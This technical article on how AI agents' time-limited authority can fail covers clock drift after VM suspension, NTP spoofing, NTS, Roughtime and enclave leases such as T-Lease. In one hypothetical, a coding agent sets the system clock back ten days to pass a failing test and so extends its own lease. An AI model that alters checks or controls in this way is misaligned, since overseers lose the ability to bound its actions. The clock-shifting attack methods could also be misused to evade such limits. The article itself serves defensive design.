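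A customer of the hosting company Fly.io documented a case in *Outdated System Time after Suspension* (2025). The machine went to sleep at 18:20:32. At 18:54:07, after it had woken, the application's log gave the time as 18:20:26, nearly 34 minutes slow, and four seconds later the clock was still just as far behind. The customer noticed the problem only because the application failed to decode a signed credential. In an earlier thread, *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, another customer reported that every request failed its signature check until the clock corrected itself. The errors alerted both customers, but an agent that compared the first machine's clock with an 18:30 deadline would have kept working past the deadline without any error message.

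Hosting companies can fix this. *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications* (Orlenko, 2026) describes a newer Firecracker setting that moves the guest's clock forward on restore. Prisma's guests can also read the host's clock directly, without a network request, and correct their own by the difference. The software keeps the machine from sleeping halfway through the correction. But support is uneven. Orlenko reports that VMClock, a device meant to solve the problem for virtual machines generally, could so far only alert a guest that a restore had happened, and only with the latest software. In the same month, developers at Proxmox, which makes software for managing virtual machines, were still discussing an option to reset a guest's clock after it resumes (Proxmox, 2026).

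A host can also start several guests from one snapshot. For this reason, the Linux kernel mailing list's *ptp* (2025), a proposed change to VMClock, adds a counter to the device. In a later version reproduced by LWN, the counter rises only when a host loads a snapshot, so that guests can replace identifiers that should be unique. Guests need to replace their leases too. If a host starts two copies of the booking agent from one snapshot, both have the same lease and fencing token, 33, and a server that refuses only lower numbers will accept requests from both.

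### Pauses in an agent's working loop

Long gaps are a normal part of an AI agent's work, whereas a database program may stall for minutes once a year. The model may take a minute or more to reply. If the reply contains a tool call (a request for an action such as a booking), the host program may hold it in a queue or wait for a person to approve it. The host program then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

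Some companies sell pausing as a feature. Watasu (2026) suggests putting an agent's machine to sleep while it waits for an approval, a usage limit or a person's return from lunch. When one of Watasu's machines wakes, its clock jumps forward, so a new reading will be correct, but anything the program calculated from an earlier reading is out of date. E2B, which rents out similar machines, keeps sleeping ones indefinitely and wakes them in about a second. It restores running processes and loaded variables, so a variable that recorded two hours of authority left on Friday evening will still show two hours on Monday morning.

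In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp treat the gap between checking authority and acting as a general weakness in how organisations authorise agents. Systems commonly check authority when a session begins or when they issue a credential, and don't check again before each action. This mattered less when a human worker was present, because someone who loses authority in the middle of a task usually stops. Bucci and colleagues therefore want systems to evaluate authority at the moment of each action. They acknowledge that a race between using authority and revoking it is unavoidable, and the same is true of expiry.

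### Sixty seconds left and a ninety-second model call

Suppose the booking agent's authority ends at 18:00:00 and the host program checks it once, at the start of each loop.

| Time | Event | Authority left |
|---|---|---|
| 17:59:00 | Host program checks the lease and calls the model | 60 s |
| 18:00:00 | Lease expires | none |
| 18:00:30 | Model's reply arrives, with a hotel booking to make | expired 30 s ago |
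| 18:00:31 | Host program runs the booking tool | expired 31 s ago |

The check passes and the booking is late even though every clock is correct. To catch this, the host program must read the clock again after the reply arrives and before it runs the tool. At 18:00:30 it would find that the lease had expired and refuse to make the booking. One reply can contain several tool calls, so the program has to repeat the check before each one. The earlier check is still worth keeping because it avoids paying for model calls after the lease has ended.

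The tool can also cause a delay after the second check. If the model had replied in 50 seconds, that check would have passed at 17:59:50, with ten seconds left. A tool that then took 25 seconds to load the hotel's website and fill in a form would pay at 18:00:15. The tool therefore needs to check the time itself immediately before it sends the payment. After that, only the network and the hotel's server can add delay. This delay is usually well under a second, but occasionally as long as GitHub's 90 seconds.

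The hotel's server can catch network delay if the request carries an expiry time and the server checks it on arrival. A gap remains between when the server checks the expiry and when it records the booking. This gap normally lasts milliseconds, but a server can stall too. To remove it completely, a designer has to join the check and the action so that nothing can come between them, as some lease systems attempt to do.

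Most services won't check the user's time limit, so the host program can allow for the time an action takes. If a booking takes up to 40 seconds, the program refuses to start one unless at least 40 seconds remain, plus any margin for clock error. A timer that cancels the tool at 18:00:00 can also prevent steps the tool hasn't yet taken, but it can't recall a payment request that has already been sent.

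The host program also needs to recheck the time after waiting for human approval. If the agent proposes a hotel at 17:50 and the user taps "approve" at 18:20, the program should not treat the tap as proof that the lease is still running. It can tell the user that the time limit has passed and ask whether to extend it for this booking. That works when the approver issued the agent's authority, but a colleague who approves expenses may have no power to renew it. A booking that the user approves at 17:50 is also late if it sits in a queue until 18:10.

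When someone reopens a session after several days, the conversation still contains the times the host program wrote into it earlier, and language models are poor at detecting that time has passed. The host program should add the current time and recalculate the agent's remaining authority before the model's first new reply. If the agent's machine was asleep, a program on another computer, whose clock kept running, should do this check.

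## How network time is falsified and how it can be authenticated

An agent that checks the time immediately before every action can still act after its authority expires if its clock is wrong. Most computers set their clocks by asking a server for the time, usually with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Obleukhov (2026) explains in *NTS*, an account of Meta's public time service, that ordinary NTP has lacked authentication since 1985. The client sends a 48-byte request and accepts a 48-byte reply without verifying who sent it. Anyone who can forge or alter that reply can extend or end an agent's authority without access to the agent, its credential or its machine.

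### How NTP sets a clock

A client can't simply copy the time from a server's reply, because that reading is already out of date when it arrives. The client first has to estimate how long the message took, and it uses four timestamps to do so:

- `T1`: the client's clock when it sends the request
- `T2`: the server's clock when the request arrives
- `T3`: the server's clock when it sends the reply
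- `T4`: the client's clock when the reply arrives

From these, the client calculates the round-trip delay and the offset, which is how far the server's clock is ahead of its own:

`delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)`

`offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2`

Suppose the machine that runs the booking agent is three seconds slow, and a message takes 20 milliseconds in each direction.

| Timestamp | Whose clock | Reading |
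|---|---|---|
| `T1` | client | 17:59:57.000 |
| `T2` | server | 18:00:00.020 |
| `T3` | server | 18:00:00.021 |
| `T4` | client | 17:59:57.041 |

The delay is 41 − 1 = 40 milliseconds. The offset is (3.020 + 2.980) / 2 = 3.000 seconds, so the client moves its clock forward by exactly the right amount.

The answer is exact only because the two journeys took equally long. If the request takes `a` and the reply takes `b`, then `T2 − T1` is the true offset plus `a`, and `T3 − T4` is the true offset minus `b`. Their average is the true offset plus an error of `(a − b) / 2`. The error is largest when the whole delay, `a + b`, occurs on one journey, so it can't exceed half the delay, or 20 milliseconds here. This is the half round trip that ClockBound includes in its error bound.

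This limit assumes that `T2` and `T3` are honest. If an attacker can write those two numbers, the arithmetic sets no limit at all.

NTP software has some protection against bad readings. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) notes that a full client exchanges at least eight messages with a server before it synchronises. The client can also query several servers and ignore any that disagree with the rest. But most laptops and other devices use a simplified client that takes the time from a single server, according to *Securing time with NTS*, a talk by a developer of time software.

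### How far an attacker can shift a clock

An attacker has the most control on the network path between the client and the server, for example by running the Wi-Fi network that the user's laptop has joined. Attackers elsewhere can put themselves on the path by corrupting the lookup that turns a name such as time.apple.com into a numerical address, or by announcing false routes so that other networks send them the traffic.

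Malhotra and colleagues tested two versions of ntpd, the reference program for NTP. Once it is running, ntpd refuses any change larger than 1,000 seconds (about 16 minutes) and exits. An attacker can make many smaller changes instead, but must wait 5 or 15 minutes between them, depending on the version. At 16 minutes a step, shifting a clock by a year takes at least 114 days.

That is a slow way to make an expired web certificate look valid, but it is fast enough to keep a lease from expiring. A clock set back 16 minutes every 15 minutes never reaches an 18:00 deadline.

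Much larger changes were possible when ntpd started up. Many operating systems ran it with an option to accept any time at first, since a clock can drift a long way while a machine is off. In the tests, both versions accepted a single step of ten years, backwards or forwards. Malhotra and colleagues also found a fault that let an attacker make the large change later, when the user was less likely to notice, and then restore the right time. An agent's clock might therefore be wrong only for the minute in which the agent makes a purchase after its deadline. The agent's log would also show the false time, so an auditor would see a purchase dated before the deadline.

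An attacker who can't see the traffic has to guess `T1`, because the server's reply must contain a copy of it. `T1` serves as a nonce, a number used only once, so a reply containing it must be newer than the query. Malhotra and colleagues estimate that `T1` has about 32 unpredictable bits, which gives a blind guess roughly a one in four billion chance of being right. But ntpd didn't check the nonce in the messages that servers use to make clients query them less often. A single forged message could stop a client from querying its server for about a year.

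Such a client relies on its own clock, without correction. At a drift of 20 parts per million, the clock would be about ten minutes off after a year, though a virtual machine or a heavily loaded computer could drift much further. The developers of ntpd fixed this fault after Malhotra and colleagues reported it. The group also showed how an attacker who is not on the network path between client and server could shift the client's clock, which worked on a small but not negligible share of machines.

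Someone who runs a time server, or takes one over, can give its clients the wrong time without forging anything. In the group's incomplete map of about 13 million possible NTP servers, each of the 50 with the most clients supplied time to at least 24,500. Even without an attacker, 1.7 million of the servers were off by at least ten seconds.

The servers at the top of this hierarchy get the time from atomic clocks or navigation satellites. Satellite signals are faint when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. A time server that follows the fake signal passes the false time to all its clients. Google can compare its satellite receivers with its atomic clocks, but a small operator with one receiver cannot make this check.

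The software that Malhotra and colleagues tested dates from 2015 or earlier, and newer programs may resist some of these attacks. But the fixes don't authenticate ordinary replies, so an attacker on the network path can still falsify the time in them.

### What a false time does to an agent's authority

When an agent's authority expires at a set deadline, setting the checker's clock back lets the agent act after the deadline, and setting it forward makes the agent stop early. The effect reverses for the issuer, the machine that writes the deadline. If the issuer's clock is a day fast when the user approves the London trip, "24 hours from now" becomes 18:00 on 7 December, a day later than it should be.

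Shifting an expiry over the network is much harder, but still possible, when the host program measures it as a duration on a monotonic clock. Time software corrects a clock's rate as well as its setting, and on Linux the ordinary monotonic clock follows the rate corrections. Ntpd limits these to 500 parts per million, so a false time source could lengthen or shorten a 24-hour lease by about 43 seconds.

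Malhotra and colleagues list how far an attacker would have to move a clock to undermine various systems:

| Target | Shift needed |
|---|---|
| Web certificates | years |
| Signed name-lookup records | months |
| Stored name lookups, signed routing data | days |
| Bitcoin | hours |
| Signed requests to web services, Kerberos logins | minutes |

Agents' leases fall in the lower half of this table. Moving the clock back by a day doubles the length of the 24-hour booking lease, and moving it back by ten minutes doubles that of a ten-minute lease.

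Services also have some accidental protection in the case described in the last row. Many reject requests whose timestamps are too far from their own clocks, to stop anyone from recording a valid request and resending it later. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, allowed a difference of 15 minutes. If an attacker sets the host program's clock back by an hour, the agent can keep deciding to act, but a service with that limit will refuse its requests. The check doesn't cover the agent's actions on the user's own computer, such as deleting files.

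Setting clocks forward can stop many agents at once. Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents with 24-hour leases, all on machines that get the time from one source. If that source jumps ahead by a day, every lease appears to have expired as soon as the machines accept the new time. In each agent's log, this looks like an ordinary expiry.

A larger jump can also prevent renewal. To renew a lease, the host program usually connects to the issuer's server and checks its certificate, a signed statement that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key for a limited period. If its clock is far enough ahead, the program rejects every certificate as expired. The jump needed is shrinking as certificate lifetimes get shorter. Obleukhov gives the maximum lifetime of a newly issued public certificate as 398 days until March 2026, 200 days since then, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.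 In 2029, a program whose clock is seven weeks fast will reject every valid public certificate.

### Accidents at time services

On 19 November 2012, two public time servers run by the US Naval Observatory gave a time about 12 years in the past. Malhotra and colleagues report that routers, office telephone exchanges and servers that check employees' logins failed. If a system checking an AI agent's authority had accepted this time, an expiry deadline of 18:00 the next day would have appeared to be about 12 years away.

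The 1,000-second limit should have protected clients that were already running ntpd, since the program exits when it meets a change larger than that. This was the only safeguard that had worked, but some operating systems seem to have restarted ntpd automatically to keep the time service available, and a newly started ntpd accepted whatever time it received.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps official US time, had two failures in December 2025. In one, on 6 December, the single caesium clock that supplied all the internet time servers at its Gaithersburg campus failed and shifted by about −10 milliseconds, according to a notice quoted in Feedbagel's *NIST Gaithersburg Atomic Clock Failure Causes -10ms Time Step on Internet Time*. A client that queried several of the seven affected servers named in the notice would have found that they agreed, because they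 all depended on the same clock. One of the seven handled only authenticated requests, so its clients could verify where the time came from and still receive the wrong time. Some monitoring equipment at the site also failed.

The other failure was at NIST's campus in Boulder, Colorado, which lost mains power on 17 December. NIST scientist Patla (2025) wrote in *NIST station missing data* that the outage was planned because of severe weather and that a backup power system then failed. NIST warned that its Boulder servers no longer had an accurate time reference (Tom's Hardware, *NIST warns several of its Internet Time Service servers may be inaccurate*).

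The actual error was tiny. In *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power*, a member of the time service's staff explains that a generator failed after running for two days, leaving the laboratory without mains or generator power for about two hours, but batteries kept all the clocks running. After regaining some of their monitoring, the staff found that the time signal had probably stayed within 5 microseconds, and they left the servers on. Michigan Public's *How a power outage in Colorado caused U.S. official time to be* (2025) puts the error at 4.8 microseconds.

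Neither NIST failure would have affected a lease measured in hours, or even seconds. But for a while, the people running the Boulder service couldn't be sure how accurate it was, and their clients knew even less. An issuer who depends on a single time service, however good, cannot independently check a warning like NIST's.

Another possible failure has a known date. NTP counts seconds from the start of 1900 in a 32-bit field, which will overflow in February 2036. Software that handles the overflow badly could be 136 years out. The IETF (2026) minutes of a July meeting record that the International Telecommunication Union had asked its time group about rollovers due between 2036 and 2038. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards.)

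### Network Time Security

NTP has long had optional authentication with a secret key shared by the client and server. Someone has to install each key by hand. At the time of Malhotra and colleagues' study, few clients used this authentication, and NIST issued keys only to users who registered by post or fax.

Network Time Security (NTS) does the same job automatically. Franke, Sibold and colleagues define it in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, an IETF standard from 2020, and Obleukhov describes how it works in practice:

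1. The client opens an encrypted connection to the server, of the kind that secure websites use, and checks the server's certificate.
2. Both sides derive secret keys from the connection. The server also gives the client eight cookies, which are encrypted copies of the keys that only the server can read, and closes the connection.
3. To get the time, the client sends an ordinary NTP request with one of the cookies, a random identifier and an authenticator, a code that nobody can compute without the keys.
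4. The server recovers the keys from the cookie and checks the code. It replies with the time, the same identifier, a new authenticator and a fresh cookie.

An NTS server doesn't have to store each client's keys, because every request carries them. This makes NTS practical for a public service with a very large number of users.

NTS guarantees that the reply came from the intended server, that nobody altered it, and that it answers this particular request, so an attacker on the path can no longer substitute another time. The identifier that ties a reply to its request matters as much as the authenticator. In the broadcast mode of an older form of authenticated NTP, a server sends the time to many clients without waiting for requests. Malhotra and Goldberg found, in *Attacking NTP's Authenticated Broadcast Mode*, that an attacker on the path could replay old but genuine messages and hold a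 client at one time indefinitely. If a checker used a clock held before an agent's deadline in this way, the agent's authority would never expire.

An attacker can still block NTS messages, which leaves the client's clock to drift. NTS also does not protect against a server that sends the wrong time, as the authenticated server at Gaithersburg did.

Nijveld, whose organisation develops the time program ntpd-rs, says in the summary of the talk *Securing time with NTS* that NTS "has seen very little adoption so far". The talk adds that almost every device still uses unauthenticated NTP by default. Meta's service began to support NTS in October 2026, which gives users one more large public source. Obleukhov asks the maintainers of time software for Android and iOS to add NTS support.

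A shared default source is harder to provide. Many systems use the NTP Pool, a large group of independent servers that share one name. With NTS, each server would need a certificate for that name, and any operator could then impersonate the others. *NTS extensions for enabling pools* (Venhoek, 2026) proposes an intermediate server that handles the key exchange and distributes clients among the time servers behind it. Clients then have to trust whoever runs the intermediate server to choose good time servers. An experimental pool of this kind had about 20 servers in July 2026, according to the IETF minutes.

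### A 400-millisecond delay

NTS authenticates a message's contents but not how long it took to arrive. Suppose the clock that was three seconds slow now uses NTS, and an attacker on the path holds the reply for 400 milliseconds before forwarding it unaltered. `T4` becomes 17:59:57.441, and the offset is (3.020 + 2.580) / 2 = 2.800 seconds. The client moves its clock forward by 2.8 seconds instead of 3, so it ends up 200 milliseconds slow even though the authenticator is valid.

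If the attacker delays the request instead, `T2` and `T3` are each 400 milliseconds later, so the calculated offset is 3.200 seconds and the clock ends up 200 milliseconds fast. This makes the agent more likely to stop before its authority expires, whereas delaying replies makes it more likely to act after expiry.

Nobody would notice 200 milliseconds in the London booking, where it is about one part in 430,000 of the lease, but it is a fifth of a one-second lease. If the attacker also makes the issuer's clock 200 milliseconds fast, the two clocks are 400 milliseconds apart, and the issuer may start agent B 400 milliseconds before agent A stops. This applies only to a lease with a deadline.

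The shift doesn't build up, because each exchange measures the offset afresh. An attacker who delays every reply by 400 milliseconds keeps the clock 200 milliseconds slow but can't push it further. The client can also detect that something has changed, because the round trip takes 440 milliseconds instead of 40.

A clock that reports its own error handles this well. Its interval extends at least 220 milliseconds, half of 440, either side of its reading. If the reading is 200 milliseconds slow, the later end of the interval is still at least 20 milliseconds ahead of the true time, so a holder that goes by that end stops in time. When the clock is right, however, a 220-millisecond margin uses up more than a fifth of a one-second lease.

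A client could instead discard any reply that takes longer than, say, 100 milliseconds, which would limit the error to 50 milliseconds. But the attacker could then prevent the client from getting the time by delaying every reply. Very short leases need a network path that outsiders can't interfere with, or a method that doesn't compare wall clocks.

### The first correct time

An NTS client starts by checking the server's certificate, which is valid only between a start date and an end date. A client that doesn't know the date can't tell whether the certificate is currently valid, yet it is contacting the server to learn the date. Simple devices without a battery for their clock have this problem every time they start, and a virtual machine restored from an old snapshot may have it too.

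Obleukhov describes two common workarounds and considers both bad. One is to skip the date check until the clock is set. This leaves the machine unprotected at start-up, when time software also tends to accept the largest changes. An attacker who has obtained an expired certificate's key could pose as the time server and supply a date on which that certificate was still valid. The machine would then use the false date for every later check.

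The other way to handle inaccurate clocks is to allow some slack. Without it, if a server obtains a certificate at 12:00:00 and a client's clock reads 11:59:30, the client rejects the certificate as not yet valid. Issuers therefore date certificates a few minutes early, and clients accept them slightly outside their stated period without reporting an error. This helps when a clock is wrong by minutes, but not when it is a month behind.

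Shorter certificate lifetimes make the problem worse. Suppose a machine's clock stops for 90 days while the machine is in storage, then resumes from the old date. When certificates could last 398 days, many of those the machine encountered would have been issued before its clock stopped, so it could still accept them. When the limit is 47 days, every valid certificate will have been issued after the date on its clock, and it will reject them all. Obleukhov adds that frequent renewal will have to run unattended, and a renewal program on a machine with the wrong time may fail, or keep reissuing certificates, without anyone noticing. A program that renews agents' leases could fail in the same way.

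### Roughtime and proof of a wrong server

Roughtime is a protocol for a client that does not know the time. Malhotra co-wrote early drafts, and Ladd and Dansarie (2026) describe the current version in *Roughtime*. The client starts with a list of servers and a long-term public key for each. These keys have no expiry date, so the client can verify a server's signature without knowing the date.

In Roughtime, the client sends a nonce, and the server signs a reply that depends on it. The reply contains a time and a radius, which is the server's estimate, in seconds, of how far off that time could be. The server signs with a temporary key that is valid only between two stated times, but the client checks those limits against the time in the reply, not with its own clock. This removes the circular step in NTS. A client can use Roughtime to get an approximate date, check an NTS server's certificate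 against that date, and then use NTS to set its clock precisely.

A valid reply proves that the server signed this time after it received the request. It doesn't prove that the time is right. To test that, the client queries at least three servers run by different organisations, one after another, and derives each new nonce from the previous server's reply. Anyone who later examines the replies can confirm the order in which the servers produced them. For any reply `i` that came before reply `j`, the following must hold:

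`time_i − radius_i ≤ time_j + radius_j`

Suppose server A replies with 18:00:00, then B with 17:00:00 and C with 18:00:01, each with a radius of three seconds. A's earliest possible time is 17:59:57, and B's latest is 17:00:03. B replied after A, so at least one of them was wrong. The signed replies prove this, because neither operator can deny having sent its own. C's reply suggests that B was wrong.

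One pass through the servers doesn't always reveal a wrong clock. If A and B are correct and C, queried last, is an hour fast, C's reply shows a later time than theirs, as it should, and the rule holds. The client therefore queries the same servers again in the same order. A's second reply comes after C's first but shows a time almost an hour earlier, which breaks the rule.

The client can send the whole record to whoever maintains its list of servers. Ladd and Dansarie don't define who maintains the lists, who judges the reports, or when a server loses its place. They suggest that one simple option is an online forum where people review cases. So Roughtime may deter an operator from giving out false times, and it can warn the client immediately, but removing a dishonest server depends on institutions that the specification doesn't create. Roughtime also can't detect an error if all the servers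 give the same wrong time. The only signature scheme it supports isn't secure against quantum computers, which is a problem because the design relies on keys staying in use for years.

Roughtime is too coarse for very short leases. It counts in whole seconds and assumes that every day has 86,400 of them. APNIC's *Revisiting Time* (2026) explains that UTC occasionally has an extra leap second to keep it within 0.9 seconds of time based on the Earth's rotation. Servers without information about leap seconds should therefore state a radius of at least three seconds. A radius of three seconds makes no practical difference to a 24-hour lease, but it is longer than a one-second lease.

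Even so, a rough time can limit attacks on a precise one. Ladd and Dansarie suggest that a client take a Roughtime measurement and then let the possible error grow with the assumed drift of its own clock:

`possible error after d seconds = measurement error + d × drift`

With a measurement error of 3 seconds and a drift of 20 parts per million, the true time is within 4.7 seconds of the client's corrected reading after a day and within 15.1 seconds after a week. The client can reject any NTP reading outside that range, which limits an attacker who could otherwise have moved the clock by ten years to a shift of a few seconds. The calculation fails if the clock stops, for example because a host pauses the virtual machine, so the client needs a new measurement after any interruption.

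Roughtime is close to publication as an experimental specification, a lower status than a standard. The IETF's steering group approved it in March 2026, and in July it was with the editor who prepares documents for publication. The working group's mailing list (IETF, 2026) carried no announcement of its publication between July and 1 October.

McDonald (2026), who passed on the approval notice in *Document Action*, wrote that cloud companies and content delivery networks had already deployed Roughtime widely. But at the IETF's July test event, programs written to different drafts had trouble working together, and few supported one of the two ways of sending messages. An operator who wants to use Roughtime for agents will probably need to test each server on the list.

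### Khronos and the honest majority

Khronos, which RFC 9523 described in February 2024, uses statistics instead of signatures. It runs alongside an ordinary NTP client and needs no change to the servers. Khronos assembles a large pool of time servers and regularly queries a random sample of them. It discards the highest and lowest thirds of the answers and compares the average of the rest with the local clock. If the remaining answers are too far apart, or too far from the clock, it draws another sample. After several failures, it queries the whole pool.

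If the client samples 15 servers, it keeps the middle five answers. An attacker whose servers all report the same false time needs at least ten of the 15 to fill those five places. With fewer, at least one honest answer remains among the five and conflicts with any false ones. If the attacker controls a fifth of a large pool, the chance of having ten or more servers in a sample is about one in 9,000. If the attacker controls half the pool, the chance rises to about one in seven. The false time must also be close to the client's current time to pass the other test, so the attacker would have to get such a sample repeatedly to shift the clock by a large amount.

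The protection therefore depends on which servers are in the pool. Khronos clients find servers through name lookups, so an attacker who controls those lookups while a client is assembling its pool can fill it with false servers. An attacker on the client's own internet connection can also forge every reply unless the replies are authenticated. NTS prevents this forgery but can't detect a dishonest server, which Khronos protects against, so the two work better together.

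Khronos doesn't need a certificate, so it can run on a machine that doesn't know the date. But at first start, the machine's own clock is no use for checking the servers' answers, so Khronos has to rely on the server pool alone. It also produces no evidence that others can check. A client may correctly reject a false time and still be unable to show anyone which server sent it. Ladd and Dansarie stress this difference between Khronos and Roughtime. Most devices seem to take the time from a single server, with no equivalent of Khronos's sampling.

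An issuer with 24-hour leases can get adequate protection from a simpler arrangement that combines authenticated time from three servers, whose operators and underlying clocks are independent, with a rough check of the time at start-up. This would have caught the 12-year error of 2012, and it would catch a false server on a hotel's Wi-Fi. It would not stop someone with administrator rights on the agent's machine from changing the clock after the correct time has arrived.

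## When someone who controls the machine can change its clock

Users often give AI agents administrator rights so that the agents can install software and change settings. The same rights let an agent change the machine's clock.

An agent could extend its own authority this way by accident. Suppose a coding agent has a lease until 18:00 and is trying to fix a test that fails because a certificate expired last week. It sets the computer's date back ten days, and the test passes. But the host program compares the same clock with the 18:00 deadline, so the agent now has ten more days. If ntpd were running, it would exit rather than correct a change this large.

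Timing the lease on a monotonic clock prevents this accident but doesn't stop a determined administrator, who can edit the stored record of the lease or replace the host program.

The machine's owner may also want a lease to last longer than the issuer intended. For example, a company might supply an agent that runs on its customers' servers for a paid month. Most research on trusted leases concerns this kind of case, where the issuer doesn't trust the owner of the holder's machine.

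### Enclaves have no clock of their own

An enclave is an area of memory that the processor protects so that even the operating system can't read or change the program inside. If the checker runs in an enclave, an administrator can't edit its code or the expiry time it holds in memory. But the checker still has to get the time from outside the enclave.

Intel's enclave technology, SGX, used to include a function that supplied trusted time. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, a compromised operating system could delay the function's replies. Intel has since removed the function from its Linux software. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* confirms that SGX gives enclaves on Linux servers no way to get trusted time, and says that some cloud companies use a remote time source instead.

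### Why no single clock is enough

*T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) presents a lease designed for enclaves on machines whose operating system an attacker fully controls. The attacker can reset clocks, change their speed, pause the program, delay its messages and slow the processor. The paper assumes that the processor works as designed, and it excludes attacks that exploit bugs in the enclave's program or deduce its secrets from side effects such as timing.

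They compared the time sources on an ordinary Intel machine:

| Time source | Enclave reads it through the operating system | Operating system can alter it | Cost of a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting loop in software | no | yes | low |
| Processor's time-stamp counter | no (second version of SGX) | yes | low |
| Motherboard timer | yes | yes | medium |
| Network card's clock | yes | yes | medium |
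| Security chip | yes | no | high |

An enclave needs a clock that it can read directly and that the operating system can't alter, but no source in the table meets both conditions.

The security chip, or Trusted Platform Module (TPM), comes close to providing trustworthy time because it can sign its readings, but the operating system delivers them and can delay them. If the enclave requests the time at 17:59 and the operating system holds the reply until 18:20, the enclave receives a genuine reading of 17:59 and lets the agent act. The enclave can't measure the delay without a second clock. A signed reading also takes 50 to 600 milliseconds, which is too slow for a database but hardly matters for a booking agent.

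In the second version of SGX, an enclave can directly read the processor's time-stamp counter, which goes up at a steady rate. An attacker can still pause the enclave, set the counter back and let the enclave continue, or run the enclave in a virtual machine and slow the counter. If the counter runs at half speed, a 24-hour lease lasts 48 hours.

### How T-Lease checks the processor's counter

T-Lease uses the time-stamp counter and adds three protections. The first works because an attacker has to interrupt the enclave before changing the counter. At each interrupt, the processor saves the enclave's position in its program to a fixed place in memory. T-Lease writes a zero there and checks it later. If the zero is still there, no interrupt has occurred, and T-Lease adds the time since the last check to the lease's elapsed time.

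After an interrupt, the issuer leaves out the time it can't verify and keeps counting. Its count can only be too low, so it releases the lease late, which is safe because the holder must stop using the lease before the issuer releases it. The holder can't do the same, because its lease may have run out during the interruption. It has to renew the lease, and both the request and the reply must fall within one uninterrupted period.

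In the tests, uninterrupted periods averaged 15 milliseconds at normal priority and 650 milliseconds when the program had real-time priority. Even at 650 milliseconds, a holder would renew about 133,000 times in 24 hours. The issuer's server can handle these renewals without asking the user, but the holder can't work offline.

T-Lease is better at preventing two holders from overlapping than at enforcing a fixed end time. If the owner of the issuer's machine pauses the issuer's enclave for six hours, the issuer doesn't count those hours, and the lease ends six hours late.

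The second protection checks the counter's speed by timing an operation of known length. Trach and colleagues time requests to the processor's random-number generator, which has its own clock, because an attacker could slow the processor's ordinary instructions along with the counter. Six requests should take between about 7,500 and 10,500 ticks of the counter. This range is wide enough for an attacker to slow the counter by about 40% or speed it up by about 45% with a good chance of avoiding detection.

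To allow for this, the issuer's version of the lease has to be longer than the holder's. Trach and colleagues calculated that it should be 2.64 times as long but used a factor of 2 in their experiments as a compromise, which isn't always enough. Suppose the holder counts 10 seconds on a counter that runs 40% slow, and the issuer counts 20 seconds on one that runs 45% fast. The issuer releases the lease after 13.8 seconds, but the holder doesn't stop until 16.7 seconds, so two agents can act at once for almost three seconds.

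The third protection stops an attacker from pausing the enclave between checking the lease and acting. An enclave can affect the outside world only by writing to memory it shares with ordinary software, usually to make a system call (a request to the operating system, such as to send a message). T-Lease uses an Intel feature called TSX to put the lease check and this write into a single transaction. If an interrupt arrives partway through, the processor undoes everything in the transaction.

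The operating system can still delay the message afterwards. It could receive a payment request at 17:59:59 and send it at 18:30. Trach and colleagues treat such delays as outside T-Lease's scope, because messages can arrive late in any distributed system. So if the machine's owner is the attacker, the hotel's server must check the expiry itself.

### Overhead and model checking

T-Lease adds up to 5% overhead in most of the configurations that Trach and colleagues tested. A check takes about 30 nanoseconds without interrupts, compared with 220 milliseconds for the separate security chip in their server. The effect was larger in one of their three case studies, a protocol that lets database servers answer reads under a lease. Interrupts kept cancelling leases, so the average active period fell by a quarter, from about 247 to 185 milliseconds.

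Trach and colleagues also wrote a formal description of the protocol and checked it with a model checker, a program that examines every state a small version of a system can reach. They tested the safety property that whenever a holder has a valid lease, the issuer's record shows the same holder. They also tested that a request eventually leads to a grant and a grant to a usable lease, assuming that messages arrive within a set time and the enclave gets enough time between interrupts to do its work.

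The checker found no violations when there was no attacker and every machine used the same lease length. With an attacker who could change clock speeds by up to 50%, safety held when the issuer's lease was three times as long as the holder's. The experiments used a smaller factor. These results apply to the protocol's design and don't show that the code follows it or that the Intel features work as described.

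### The Intel features T-Lease needs

T-Lease's third protection no longer works on many of the processors it was meant for. An October 2018 update to the processors' built-in code makes every TSX transaction inside an SGX enclave abort (Intel, 2021). A 2021 update turned TSX off by default on many of the same chips. Intel's list of affected processors includes the family used in T-Lease's test server. The first update came out before the T-Lease paper, so the researchers presumably tested the transactions on a machine that didn't have the update.

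Newer server processors still have TSX. In *x86/tsx*, Borisov (2026) changed Linux's default to turn TSX on for chips without a security flaw found in 2019. That helps ordinary programs, but according to Intel's 2021 guidance, TSX transactions abort when an enclave starts them. An operator would need to test whether this happens on a newer chip before relying on T-Lease.

Intel confirmed in June 2026 that SGX is still available on its Xeon server processors, but the company has dropped SGX from its Core processors for personal computers. Most new laptops therefore can't run T-Lease.

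The assumption that secrets stored in the processor stay secret has also become less secure. In March 2026, a researcher reported extracting an SGX key from a Gemini Lake machine, the same platform as T-Lease's smaller test computer. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked recent fixes and recommended settings. That is somewhat reassuring for a cloud customer, but an owner who wants to extend a lease also has physical access and can choose not to install the fixes.

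### Leases that limit an agent to one running copy

*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases to stop a machine's owner from running several copies of the same enclave. Each copy is genuine, so each passes the checks that prove which program an enclave contains. Without a limit, an owner could run ten copies of the booking agent under one approval.

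In their design, software inside each enclave takes control about once a second, and also when the program makes a system call that could reveal or change its state. It asks a lease server whether this copy may continue, and shuts the enclave down if another copy holds the lease. The application itself needs no changes. After a lease ends, the server waits before it lets another copy start:

`earliest new grant = lease end + 2ε + P`

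Here `ε` is the most any clock can differ from the true time, so two clocks can be up to `2ε` apart. `P` is the longest the old copy can run before its next check. If `ε` is 0.1 seconds, `P` is one second, and the lease ends at 18:00:00, then the server waits until its own clock shows 18:00:01.2.

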